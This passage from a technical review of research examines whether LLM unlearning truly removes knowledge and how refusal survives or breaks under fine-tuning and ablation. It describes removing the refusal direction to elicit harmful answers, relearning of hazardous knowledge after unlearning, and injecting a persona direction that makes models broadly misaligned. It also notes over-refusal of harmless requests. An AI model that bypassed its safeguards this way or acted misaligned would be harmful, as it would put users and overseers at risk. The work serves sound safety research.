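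Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by reversing the patch. They copy a single activation from the model trained on the facts into the reference model, which was never trained on them, so any knowledge of the facts must come from the copied activation. On a forget set of 5% of TOFU, this raised the reference model's accuracy on answer tokens from 61% to 100%.

The 100% result is limited evidence, because an activation copied from one of the last layers practically determines the next word. The more useful finding is that the earliest layer at which copying worked varied by token, from fairly early to late. A test or an unlearning method that uses one fixed layer will therefore be wrong for many answers.

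Kim and colleagues ran this experiment only on the model that still had the knowledge. Copying an unlearned model's activations into the reference model would be a stricter version of the depth score. If the reference model gave the right answer more often than it does unaided, the unlearned model must have kept the knowledge. A failure would be weaker evidence, because the unlearned model might still be able to use distorted activations that the reference model can't.

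### Does locating knowledge help to remove it?

If researchers could find where a model stores a fact, they might be able to remove the fact by changing only the weights there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) presented the best-known evidence against this idea in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They applied *causal tracing* to 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. This method adds noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations a few layers at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. They then used an editing method called ROME, which changes the weights of a single layer, to make the model give a chosen false answer.

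Tracing did not predict where editing would work. At the layer editors normally use, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect how easy the edits were. ROME achieved on average more than 96% of the possible change at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The study also measured success by whether the model gave the new answer, which it can do while the old fact is still in place, perhaps because the edit added a stronger signal elsewhere. The result shows that researchers can override a fact without finding where it is stored, but removing the fact may require finding it.

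Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that whether an edit removes a fact or hides it depends on which stage of recall researchers locate. In their account, early and middle layers look up facts about a subject, and later components extract the relevant one and turn it into an answer. Methods such as causal tracing select components by their effect on the output, so they tend to find the extraction stage. Editing that stage would leave the fact available to any other route that can extract it.

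They tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using facts about which sport an athlete plays. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers (*probes*) to predict the sport from the activations and looked for the layers where accuracy rose fastest. They then retrained the models to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing either the lookup layers alone or only an equal number of weights chosen by causal tracing.

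They then retrained each edited model on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited at the components found by causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten answers, while models edited at the lookup layers recovered about 20%. The lookup edits also carried over better to multiple-choice questions. In the models edited at the causally traced components, probes on the early layers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly.

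The relearning result is the strongest of these, but it comes from only one of the study's tasks. On a broader set of facts, relearning recovered almost nothing, whichever components the researchers had edited. On another task, every athlete in the forget set played the same sport, so a model could generalise from one half of the set to the other. The probe result is partly circular, because the researchers had used probes to choose the lookup layers.

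Hase et al. and Guo et al. can both be right, since they located different things and judged success by different standards. But Lee, Hwang et al. (2025) later ran controlled experiments in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* and concluded that finding and changing specific weights does not reliably remove knowledge. In all these studies, nobody knows where the model really stores the facts, so a failure might mean that location does not matter or that the researchers located the wrong weights.

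In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose in advance which weights would store the knowledge, so they could check whether unlearning changed those weights. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on personal details of invented people, divided into groups. Training on each group's details updated only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied unlearning methods and tested whether the weights that held the forgotten details had changed more than the others. A score of 0.5 means the method targeted those weights no better than chance.

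SimNPO, which was among the best at stopping the smaller model from giving out email addresses, scored only 0.515. Two methods that first try to locate the knowledge did no better. Boglioni and colleagues compared these methods with an "oracle" that could change only the right weights. It scored 0.915, which is high because of how the oracle was designed.

To test whether the knowledge was gone, they fine-tuned the unlearned models to answer questions about *other* people whose details the models had memorised. They then counted how many of 100 forgotten people's details reappeared in 200 attempts each. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, which supports the idea that accurate location helps. But for phone and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO leaked just as little, despite targeting the right weights poorly. The oracle also used a different training objective from SimNPO. Applying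 the oracle's objective to only a random set of weights of the same size would show how much of its advantage came from having the right weights. Facts in an ordinary model may not be confined to a small set of weights.

Choosing which layers to change for each answer, rather than which weights, has also helped somewhat. Kim and colleagues' unlearning method uses the logit lens to estimate the layer where each answer token forms, and acts only on the layers up to that point. When they applied four older methods at layers chosen this way, all four produced models that behaved more like the reference model. They ran each method once, and because they measured outputs, the results can't show whether the knowledge was better removed or better hidden.

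### What fast relearning proves

The most common test for hidden knowledge is to fine-tune the unlearned model and see how quickly the knowledge returns. Researchers often fine-tune on the forget set itself, as in *BLADE* (2026), where a strong recent method lost much of its effect after one pass through the data. But this also teaches the facts again, so even a model that had lost them would relearn them. Deeb and Roger note that the number of steps relearning takes means little without a baseline.

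Lee, Kim and Jo trained their unlearned models and the retrained reference model on the forget set for one pass and compared the gains. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means equal gains, the average score was 0.20 for ROUGE, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with the correct one. A single model with that score would have gained about nine times as much as the reference model. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" training also recovered quickly. The paper's own method slowed the recovery but did not match the reference model.

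If an unlearned model relearns the forget set faster than the reference model does, that is good evidence that the unlearned model kept something about it. But it might have kept the style and format of the answers rather than the facts, and that would also speed up relearning.

Slow relearning is weaker evidence of removal. *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, compared unlearned models with a reference model that had never seen the data. Every unlearned model recovered more than the reference model on CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, but less on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The MNIST models had therefore not returned to the state of never having learned the data. Unlearning may have made them resistant to further training, or damaged them.

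*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested whether language models could relearn hazardous knowledge after unlearning it. Models treated with RMU and a variant of it regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. Some other models regained little, but only because their general abilities had already collapsed. Comparing gains can also mislead when models start from different levels, so *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares methods at points where the models have forgotten the same amount.

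Deeb and Roger's solution is to retrain on some of the forgotten facts and test on others. They chose facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then fine-tuned the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. If accuracy on the 157 returned, the fine-tuning could not have taught those answers, so they must have been in the weights all along. The recovery rate is

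accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For knowledge from pretraining, Llama 3 8B recovered at least 88% of its accuracy after each of three unlearning methods, including RMU and gradient difference. This rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing gets 25% on four-choice questions. If the original model scored 75% and the unlearned one recovered to 66%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the model would have regained only 41 of the original 50 points above chance, or 82%. Even so, the result is very hard to explain unless most of the knowledge was still there.

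Fine-tuning on data that contains none of the forgotten facts can also bring them back. *BLUR* (2025) describes models that regained hazardous biology knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless general-purpose text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that the sentence structure of the new text matters more than its topic. In one case, text with similar syntax restored the forgotten words after a few steps, while text on the same topic recovered nothing even after many. This suggests that unlearning had partly taught the model not to complete sentences of a certain form, and that fine-tuning on similar sentences reversed this.

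Recovering knowledge without any training is even more direct evidence that it was hidden, because the weights stay the same. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) recovered about twice as many forgotten answers by emphasising key words in the prompt as by sampling answers repeatedly. The emphasised words may also have served as hints, so the reference model should be given the same prompts to measure how many answers a model could guess.

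Prompting may also show differences between unlearning methods. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, scored how strongly the people and things in each prompt were connected in the source texts (the Harry Potter books and articles on US senators). Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After training on generic replacement text, the correlation was weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs, it was negative, at −0.14 to −0.25.

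Shah and colleagues infer that training on replacement text suppresses the output but leaves the retrieval routes intact, while gradient ascent damages connections that many facts share. When they rewrote prompts to name more well-connected people and things, recall rose from 11% to 69% in the replacement-text models and fell from 13% to 4% in the gradient-ascent models. The extra names could have served as clues, which might explain much of the rise but not the fall. The fall fits damage to shared connections, but the gradient-ascent models could also have learned to avoid answering any prompt that mentions many names from the forget set.

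Results on invented facts may also make unlearning look more thorough than it is. Researchers can train a reference model without the facts mainly when the original model learned them in a short fine-tune, as in TOFU. Deeb and Roger compared facts learned this way with knowledge from pretraining, and their results suggest that tests on fine-tuned facts overestimate how well unlearning holds up. The hazardous knowledge that developers most want to remove usually comes from pretraining, and retraining a model without it would be far too expensive.

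## Retraining refusal with constraints or different data

Retraining a large model from scratch is usually too expensive, but researchers can afford to repeat a short fine-tune with one thing changed. Unlike ablation and patching, this counterfactual training can test whether a behaviour could have formed without a particular feature. Studies of refusal have changed the training objective, the data, and the activations during training.

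### Holding the refusal direction in place

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can make it more likely to answer harmful requests. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train three chat models on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 ordinary dialogues. Llama 2 7B's accuracy on reasoning problems rose from 41.6% to 66.0%, but its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests and jailbreaks that it did not refuse, also rose, from 6.12% to 61.18%.

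The researchers recomputed the difference-in-means refusal direction at several points in training and measured its cosine with the original direction. In all three models the direction drifted steadily away from the original, moving most during the first pass through the data. They guessed that this drift causes the loss of safety, but at that point they had only shown a correlation.

To test the guess, they repeated the training with a penalty on movement along the original refusal direction. For answer token j at layer l, let z₀ be the value of that direction in the original model's activation and z its value at the current step of training. The new loss is

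L = L_task + α × Σ |z(l, j) − z₀(l, j)|

where L_task is the ordinary training loss, the sum runs over all layers and answer tokens, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If a token's value has moved from 3.0 to 3.5 at one layer, for example, that adds 0.5α to the loss. One version kept α at 0.1 or 0.2 throughout. Another set it to 1 or 2 for an extra opening stage, then removed the penalty and ran the ordinary training. The table gives the attack success rates.

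| Model | Before tuning | Ordinary tuning | Constant penalty | Early strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.12% | 61.18% | 28.82% | 20.49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.73% | 71.30% | 62.70% | 37.88% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.91% | 69.09% | 36.27% | 33.52% |

In Llama 2, the constant penalty prevented 59% of the increase in attack success rate and the early penalty prevented 74%. In Llama 3, the constant penalty prevented only 13%. Accuracy on the reasoning problems stayed within one point of ordinary tuning in every case. The attack success rate is measured by searching for stock refusal phrases, which can mis-score broken text, but a GPT-4o judge's scores showed the same pattern. On a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5, Llama 2's answers scored 1.20 before tuning, 3.33 after ordinary tuning, 2.06 with the constant penalty and 1.39 with the early penalty.

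The penalty also reduced the drift, as intended. Du and colleagues conclude that drift is a key cause of the safety loss.

### A general brake on change

That conclusion needs a matched random control, such as an equally strong penalty on random directions, which the study does not include. Without one, the study can't rule out a simpler explanation, that any large change to the model damages refusal and the penalty helped by limiting change in general. The penalty covers every layer and every answer token, so training has to find smaller or different weight updates, and these may leave many features besides the refusal direction closer to their original values.

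Several of the study's other results fit this explanation just as well. A strong penalty throughout training lowered attack success further but also reduced the gain on the reasoning problems, as a general limit on training would. Attack success on Llama 2 was 48.33% when the penalty covered only the last layer and 28.82% when it covered all layers, so restricting more of the model gave more protection.

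The preserved accuracy may be compatible with a constraint that only limits how much the model changes, even though a model that changes less should also learn less. The researchers found that training for longer than usual made the models less safe without improving their accuracy. Some of the change during fine-tuning therefore does nothing for the task, and a mild constraint could prevent that part without reducing accuracy.

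The same study also shows that protection does not require a penalty on the refusal direction. An earlier method called SWAT does not use this direction, and starts by training mainly the parts of the network that can be changed with the least harm to safety. It reduced Llama 2's attack success to 27.82%, about the same as the constant penalty, with slightly higher accuracy. SWAT did better than both penalties on Llama 3 (31.37%) and worse than both on Qwen2 (55.87%). SWAT might still work by reducing drift, which could be tested by measuring the refusal direction in SWAT-trained models.

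It is harder to explain why the early penalty worked. Du and colleagues suggest that a model makes its largest and most damaging updates at the start, while its loss is high, and that the penalty protects it during this period. Yet they report that the penalised stage did little for performance on the task, so the model must have learned most of the task afterwards, with nothing holding the direction in place. Perhaps it learned the style and format of the training answers in the first stage, which would have lowered the loss and made later updates smaller and less damaging. If so, a low learning rate at the start might work equally well, which would be easy to test.

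Independent evidence suggests that directions important for safety are also important for learning in general. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared the main directions in which harmful and helpful training change a model's weights. The two sets of directions overlapped more than random subspaces would, and the paper concludes that they form a general "learning subspace" with no separate region for safety. Because the study examined weights rather than activations, it does not settle what the penalty on the refusal direction did, but it makes it more plausible that restricting a direction chosen for safety also restricts much else.

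Activations usually change little along a random direction, so a control that penalised change along one with the same α would hardly affect training. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to raise α until the random penalty reduced the overall change in activations by as much as the refusal penalty did. They could also penalise a difference-in-means direction between two kinds of harmless prompt, such as questions about history and cooking, since that direction would also separate real categories of text. If refusal survived equally well under these penalties, there would be no reason to single out drift in the refusal direction.

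In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) penalised changes within a refusal subspace of several dimensions while fine-tuning chat models on only ten harmful examples. Llama 3.1 8B then gave harmful answers to 0.85% of the requests in one benchmark, compared with 70.5% after ordinary LoRA. Part of that gap may come from the kind of fine-tuning, because their method leaves the weights alone and learns small edits to the activations. The fairer baseline, the same kind of edit without the penalty, also weakened refusal, so the penalty matters. Showing that it must apply to the refusal subspace would require a comparison with penalising a random subspace of the same size. The protected model also scored lower on maths problems (67%, against 76% with LoRA), so the method probably restricted more than changes to refusal.

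Some constraints would preserve refusal regardless of which internal features produce it. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) describes adjusting each weight update so that it leaves a layer's outputs on a set of harmful prompts unchanged. Such a method can be a good defence without providing evidence about which feature matters. A defence only has to work, which may be why studies of defences often omit the controls needed to show why they work.

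### Varying how refusals begin

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) changed the data instead of the objective. Labunets argues that a single direction can control refusal because refusals in training data tend to begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry".

The argument uses *stable rank*, which measures how many directions a set of vectors effectively occupies. If the vectors are the rows of a matrix, its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … measure how much of the set lies along each of a series of perpendicular directions. The stable rank is

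(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

It is 1 when all the vectors lie on one line and 10 when they spread evenly over ten perpendicular directions.

Now take N refusals and record only the first token of each. Build a matrix with one row per refusal and one column per token in the vocabulary, and put a 1 where the refusal opens with that token and 0 everywhere else. Every row contains exactly one 1, so no two columns have a 1 in the same row, which makes the columns perpendicular. The squared singular values are then the squared lengths of the columns, and each of these is simply the number of refusals that open with that token. These counts add up to N, so

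stable rank = N / (count of the commonest opening) = 1 / (share of the commonest opening)

If all 100 refusals in a dataset open with the same token, the stable rank is 1. If 60 of them do, it is 100/60, or about 1.67, regardless of how the other 40 begin. If ten different opening tokens are used ten times each, it is 10.

This matters because of how training acts on the final layer. When the model trains on a refusal that opens with token r, the gradient of the loss pushes the last activation in the direction

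w_r − (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …)

Here w_k is the vector the model uses to score token k as the next word, and p_k is the probability it currently gives that token. If every refusal opens with "I", every push includes the vector for "I". Training then moves many different harmful prompts in nearly the same direction, and that shared direction could become the refusal direction.

The lemma is exact only for the matrix of first tokens. The model's own predictions or the earlier layers could cancel the effect. To check, Labunets paired the same 80 harmful prompts with refusals from pools of 1 to 16 openings and computed the gradients without training the model. The gradients' stable rank rose overall with the number of openings and was about twice as high in layer 7 as in the last layer. The effect therefore reaches the middle layers, where removing the refusal direction works best.

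As further evidence, a single tiny training step on a refusal moved activations along the refusal direction, while a step on a harmful answer or on random English words moved them the opposite way. Because this was a finished chat model that already had the direction, the result shows what more refusal training would do to the model but only suggests how the direction first formed.

In the main experiment, Labunets fine-tuned OLMo-2 1B, a small open chat model, to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Each version of the training data had the same questions, with refusals split equally among 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. For each version, Labunets took the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions, so that the models refused at similar rates. He then removed the difference-in-means direction from each model. With more openings, the differences between activations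 on refused and ordinary prompts had a higher stable rank, and removing the direction stopped fewer refusals.

The size of the effect is uncertain. At any point in training, removing the direction lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points in the model with 8 openings and at most 37.5 points in the one with 16. On 40 questions, those drops amount to 22 and 15 fewer refusals, a difference that chance could produce. The trend across all five versions makes the effect more credible, but it comes from one small model and one set of questions.

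The experiment has other limits. Labunets tested each direction on the same questions used to compute it. Labunets also removed only one direction, so removing several might work just as well on the models with varied refusals. The model had learned to refuse harmful requests long before the fine-tuning, which may have partly connected chemistry to that existing mechanism. The data changed both the stable rank and the effect of ablation, but this does not show that one caused the other.

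If the result holds in larger models, repetitive refusals in the training data would partly explain why Arditi and colleagues found that one direction controls refusal in many chat models. Two models could refuse the same requests at the same rate, but a single edit would remove this ability only from the one trained on repetitive refusals. The direction might also partly represent how a refusal begins, not only harm.

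### Training with the direction removed

A more direct test of formation is to remove the direction during training and see whether the model can still learn the behaviour. Researchers have blocked a persona subspace in this way to stop misalignment from forming, but in work on refusal the aim is to make the behaviour survive. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, introduced a method with four steps:

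1. Every four training steps, recompute the refusal direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts.
2. On a random share of the harmful prompts, remove the direction at every layer.
3. Train the model to refuse the harmful prompts anyway.
4. Train it on harmless prompts in the usual way, so that it stays helpful.

Recomputing the direction matters because the weights keep changing, and training could otherwise move refusal to a slightly different direction. After training, the model runs without any edit. The researchers then attacked it by setting its activations along the refusal direction to their average value on harmless prompts. The table gives the rate of harmful answers under this attack.

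| Model | Before | Ordinary refusal training | Training with the direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

The ordinary refusal training used the same data, so extra practice at refusing cannot explain the difference. General disruption does not seem to explain it either, because two other methods that train a model under noise chosen to do as much damage as possible left Llama 3 at 36.5% and 45.0%. But those methods also differ in other ways. The closest control would be removing a random direction at every step.

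A model trained like this might only have moved its refusals to a new direction that is just as easy to remove. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, therefore blocked every direction they had found so far. In each of ten rounds, they searched for a direction that stops refusals when removed and causes them when added. They put it on a list, then trained the model to refuse harmful requests with all the listed directions removed. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the listed directions, the edit replaces each activation h with

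h − QQᵀh

On harmless prompts, they trained the unedited model to keep its original answers.

For comparison, they ran a version that blocked only the newest direction in each round, so the model could return to earlier ones. Before any ablation, neither version of Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 200 harmful requests. Ablating all ten directions raised the rate of harmful answers to 97% in the comparison model, but only to 1% in the model trained with all of them blocked. This is the best-controlled result here, because the two versions differed only in which directions training could use. It shows that a model can learn to refuse without any of the directions that previously controlled its refusals.

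Not all ten directions are separate working mechanisms. Only three of them, when added on their own to harmless prompts, made the model refuse more than 90% of the time. The last five were almost inactive on harmful requests, and Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse in ways that no single direction captures. A new search on the finished model found a direction whose removal made the model give harmful answers to 17% of requests, so it still depended somewhat on single directions.

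### Redundancy without blocking

Training can also make refusal hard to remove without blocking directions. Coalson and Hong also tested models trained, with nothing blocked, on examples where an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. The next table gives the rate of harmful answers after removing one direction, averaged over two ways of finding it. The last two columns give the share of harmless requests worded like harmful ones that each trained model answered.

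| Model | Harmful: original | Harmful: refusal training | Harmful: all directions blocked | Harmless answered: refusal training | Harmless answered: all directions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 65.0% | 3.8% | 0.8% | 30% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.5% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 26% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92.0% | 3.0% | 0.8% | 40% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.0% | 32.5% | 0.0% | 100% | 76% |

In three of the four models, refusal training alone gave nearly as much resistance as blocking. But those three models also refused most of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous. They may have become so ready to refuse that losing one signal made little difference. Gemma 2 9B, which still answered every harmless request after refusal training, gained the least resistance. Unlike ordinary training, blocking therefore seems to add other routes to refusal while keeping the model fairly selective.

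The evidence for blocking is inconsistent across methods. DeepRefusal, which removes the refusal direction at random layers and tokens during training, left Llama 3 at 26.8% on the same test, worse than refusal training without blocking. Coalson and Hong could not reliably reproduce Yu and colleagues' results and left their method out of the comparison.

Disturbing a model's activations during training can concentrate refusal. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) expected the opposite in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*. They compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the original chat model, one trained with adversarial noise in its input embeddings (the initial vectors that represent each token), and one trained with such noise at the fourth layer. They decomposed the differences between activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then removed each model's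 own refusal direction.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Share of the differences along the main direction | Refusals after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise at layer 4 | 54% | 16.9% |
| Original | 49% | 20.4% |
| Noise in the embeddings | 44% | 38.1% |

The gap between the first two rows is within the margin of error, but the model with noise in its embeddings clearly resisted better. Stable rank is one divided by the share along the main direction, so these shares correspond to stable ranks of about 1.9, 2.0 and 2.3. The order fits the proposal by Labunets, since the model with the highest rank kept the most refusals. Such small differences in rank seem unlikely to explain a gap of about 20 points in refusals, so the training probably changed something else as well.

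The blocking experiments are good evidence that the usual refusal direction is one solution among several, even in models that depend on it heavily. They don't show how refusal first forms, because they all started with chat models that already refused. Those models could already recognise harmful requests, so the new training may only have had to build another link from that recognition to a refusal. A stricter test would start from a base model that rarely refuses, block the direction from the first training step, and compare how quickly refusal appears with and without the block. If blocking the direction slowed learning much more than blocking random directions did, it would be the easiest route to refusal.

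## Training again with the feature removed

Blocking a feature from the first training step is a cleaner test when the model starts without the behaviour. Broad misalignment suits this test because an ordinary chat model shows almost none of it before harmful fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) ran the test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model with 48 layers and 5,120 numbers in each activation.

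The main fine-tune used LoRA to teach the model to give reckless financial advice. A grader model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers to 83 questions for alignment and coherence, each from 0 to 100. An answer counted as broadly misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, and was not about the trained topic. The rate of broadly misaligned answers was 0% before the fine-tune and 27.7% after.

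### A subspace chosen before training

Nadaf extracted the feature from the untouched model in five steps:

1. Ask the model a question under a neutral system prompt and keep its answer.
2. Run the model on that same answer twice, once after a system prompt that describes the speaker as reckless and harmful, and once after one that describes the speaker as careful and helpful.
3. Average the activations over the answer's tokens in each run, and subtract the "careful" average from the "reckless" one.
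4. Repeat this for 12 questions, with differently worded descriptions, in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code.
5. Find the four perpendicular directions that account for most of the differences.

The answer tokens are identical in the two runs, so the differences must come from the system prompts, which describe different speakers but also differ in wording and sometimes in length. The four domains gave similar subspaces, with an overlap of 0.513 on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. Nadaf used the same method to build subspaces for writing style and for topic, and about 82% of the persona subspace lay outside the style subspace.

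Nadaf computed a separate persona subspace of up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30, and saved all three before training any of the models in the blocking experiments. Saving them first meant that Nadaf could not try many directions on a finished misaligned model and keep whichever had the largest effect, and that the directions could not themselves be products of the training.

The subspace's meaning still overlaps with the outcome even if the subspace is chosen early. Directions found by contrasting harmful and helpful speakers will probably affect how harmful the model's answers are, whatever fine-tuning does.

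### Removal during training and removal afterwards

In the main experiment, Nadaf removed the persona subspace at the three layers, for every token, throughout fine-tuning, using the same projection as Coalson and Hong. Training computed its gradients with the projection in place, so no learning signal passed back through the removed directions. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, so the test measured what the weights had learned rather than the immediate effect of an edit, which is what an ordinary ablation measures.

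Two further experiments used the same subspace. One removed it from an already trained, misaligned model only while the model was answering. The other added the subspace's leading direction to the original model. The table gives the rates of broad misalignment.

| Experiment | No intervention | Persona subspace | Matched random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed throughout training | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
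| Removed from the finished model only | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Added to the untouched model | 0% | up to 45.4% | 0% |

In the first result, none of the 2,100 answers from three training runs was misaligned. The block does not seem to have merely delayed misalignment. The rate was also zero a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. After a second pass through the data it was 0.024%, compared with 25.3% without the block. Training on reckless advice about extreme sports gave the same pattern, with a rate of 0.0% with the block and 25.9% without it.

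The misalignment did not form at all when the subspace was blocked during training, but removing the subspace from the finished model took away only 36.0% of the misalignment (95% interval 16.6% to 51.9%). The subspace therefore mattered more for forming the misalignment than for expressing it.

Nadaf gives two possible explanations. The finished model's misalignment may also arise through other routes, or removal at answering time may be a weaker operation than removal during training. The second is plausible because the edit covered only three of the 48 layers, so later layers could have written the directions back. Removing the subspace at every layer, as Arditi and colleagues did with the refusal direction, would help distinguish these explanations. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) also found a partial effect in another model from the same family. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing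 a misalignment persona*, they removed a persona direction from the finished model, and misalignment fell from 21% to 10%.

The injection experiment shows that the direction can cause misalignment, but not how much of training's effect it accounts for. Nadaf set the dose as a fraction of an activation's typical length. At doses of 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, the misalignment rate was 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. At 50%, fewer than one answer in 20 was coherent. The doses did not match how far fine-tuning moved the model along the direction, and the highest misalignment rate exceeds the whole effect of the fine-tune. The control, a random vector of the same length, rules out general disturbance as the cause, but the earlier objection to steering with villain latents also applies here.

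### Blocking the weight updates instead

Nadaf also tried to block the subspace in the weights. Each layer has two kinds of matrix that add their output directly to the activations, one at the end of the attention step and one at the end of the neuron step. Nadaf trained only those matrices, and at every step removed the part of the gradient that would have made their output change along the persona directions. Misalignment was 26.6% with this filter and 26.7% without it.

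Blocking the directions in the activations prevented misalignment, but blocking them in the weight updates had no effect. A likely reason is that the original matrices can already write along these directions, so training only has to change their inputs. For instance, it could alter early layers so that an ordinary question activates the components that respond to a reckless speaker. Activity along the subspace would then rise even though no weight update pointed along it. Measuring that activity in the filtered model would test this explanation.

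The opposite filter, which kept only the part of the gradient along the persona directions, produced 11.5% misalignment. Updates along these directions can therefore contribute to misalignment, but they are not necessary for it. This means a feature can matter to training even when the weight changes barely point along it, so a search of the weight changes alone could miss it.

Nadaf also argues that fine-tuning uses the persona subspace from the first step. The evidence is a comparison between the first weight update from insecure code and the first update from the same code presented as teaching material. The insecure version raised the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones about 7% more. But an update from harmless chat raised that relative probability more than either, and the calculation did not involve the persona subspace. The result shows that the intent behind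 the data has a small early effect, but not whether that effect works through the subspace.

### Suppression and removal

As in unlearning, a low rate of misbehaviour after an edit may mean the edit suppressed the disposition to misbehave without removing it. Nadaf tried three weight edits, one on already misaligned models and two on the untouched model, but none removed the disposition to be misaligned.

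The first edit removed the part of the total weight change that lay along the persona directions in each of three published misaligned models. That part was only about 0.3% of the change, and removing it did not clearly reduce broad misalignment more than the narrow behaviour in any of the three. The second edit was meant to remove a general disposition to be misaligned but keep the ability to write a bad character on request. It reduced the ability at least as much as the disposition.

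In the third edit, Nadaf removed the persona directions from the writing matrices at layers 18, 24 and 30 of the untouched model, then injected the direction again. The shift towards misaligned answers began at the same dose as in the unedited model and rose about 1.2 times as steeply. If the edit had removed the disposition, a larger dose should have been needed to bring it out. When Nadaf repeated the extraction on the edited model, about 97% of the new subspace lay inside the one the edit was meant to clear.

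The unchanged dose is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same dose would be expected to work after the edit. Injection adds the direction to the activations without going through the edited matrices, and the edit did not change the later layers that respond to it. The repeated extraction is more informative. It shows that the other layers still write the difference between reckless and careful speakers along the same directions, so the edit had missed most of the sources.

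These failures are weak evidence about whether a better edit could work. All three edits relied on the assumption that the directions in which the model represents the persona are also the right ones to delete from its writing matrices. The filtered-gradient result makes this doubtful. Nadaf also measured all three edits by the probabilities of fixed answers, so none has been checked against text that the edited models wrote.

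The same distinction applies to the model trained with the subspace blocked. It may still have the persona despite its rate of 0.0%, since the untouched model also scores 0% and injection raises that to 45.4%. If the block only prevented a change, the blocked model should respond to injection just as the untouched model does. That result would fully support a claim of prevention, because the untouched model is the reference here, as the retrained model is in unlearning. To support a claim of removal, the blocked model would have to respond less to injection than the untouched one. Nadaf did not inject the direction into the blocked model.

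### Whether the model learned the bad advice

The most serious problem with the main result is that the narrow behaviour disappeared too. Before the experiment, Nadaf required that the blocked model still give reckless financial advice at a rate within 5 percentage points of the ordinary fine-tune, but the rate fell from 0.902 to 0.000.

The model in this experiment scored 0.0% for broad misalignment, but it also didn't give the bad advice it was fine-tuned on. A model that had learned nothing from the fine-tune would get the same score. To show that bad advice spreads to other topics through the persona, an experiment has to produce a model that still gives the bad advice it was trained on but doesn't become misaligned on other topics.

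The measure of narrow behaviour can't show what the model learned, because it uses the same alignment score as the measure of broad misalignment. An answer counts as broadly misaligned if it is off the trained topic and scores below 30, and as retained narrow behaviour if it is on the topic and scores below 50. If an intervention raised every answer's score to 90, both measures would drop to zero, whether or not the model had learned anything about finance.

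The overlap also undermines a control that Nadaf ran, applying the same block while training a model on good medical advice. That model retained its trained behaviour at a rate of 1.000, but for good advice, "retained" only required an alignment score of at least 50, which the model would usually reach without any training.

Two other studies did separate narrow learning from broad misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt removed a single persona direction throughout a LoRA fine-tune of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction left it at 4.4%. The model trained without the persona direction still wrote insecure code in 8.0% of its coherent code answers, compared with 10.4% for the model trained without the random direction. Whether code is secure is a separate question from whether an answer on another topic is aligned,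 so this check is independent in a way that Nadaf's is not. However, the effect is small in absolute terms, roughly 13 misaligned answers in 800 instead of 38, and it comes from one training run per condition.

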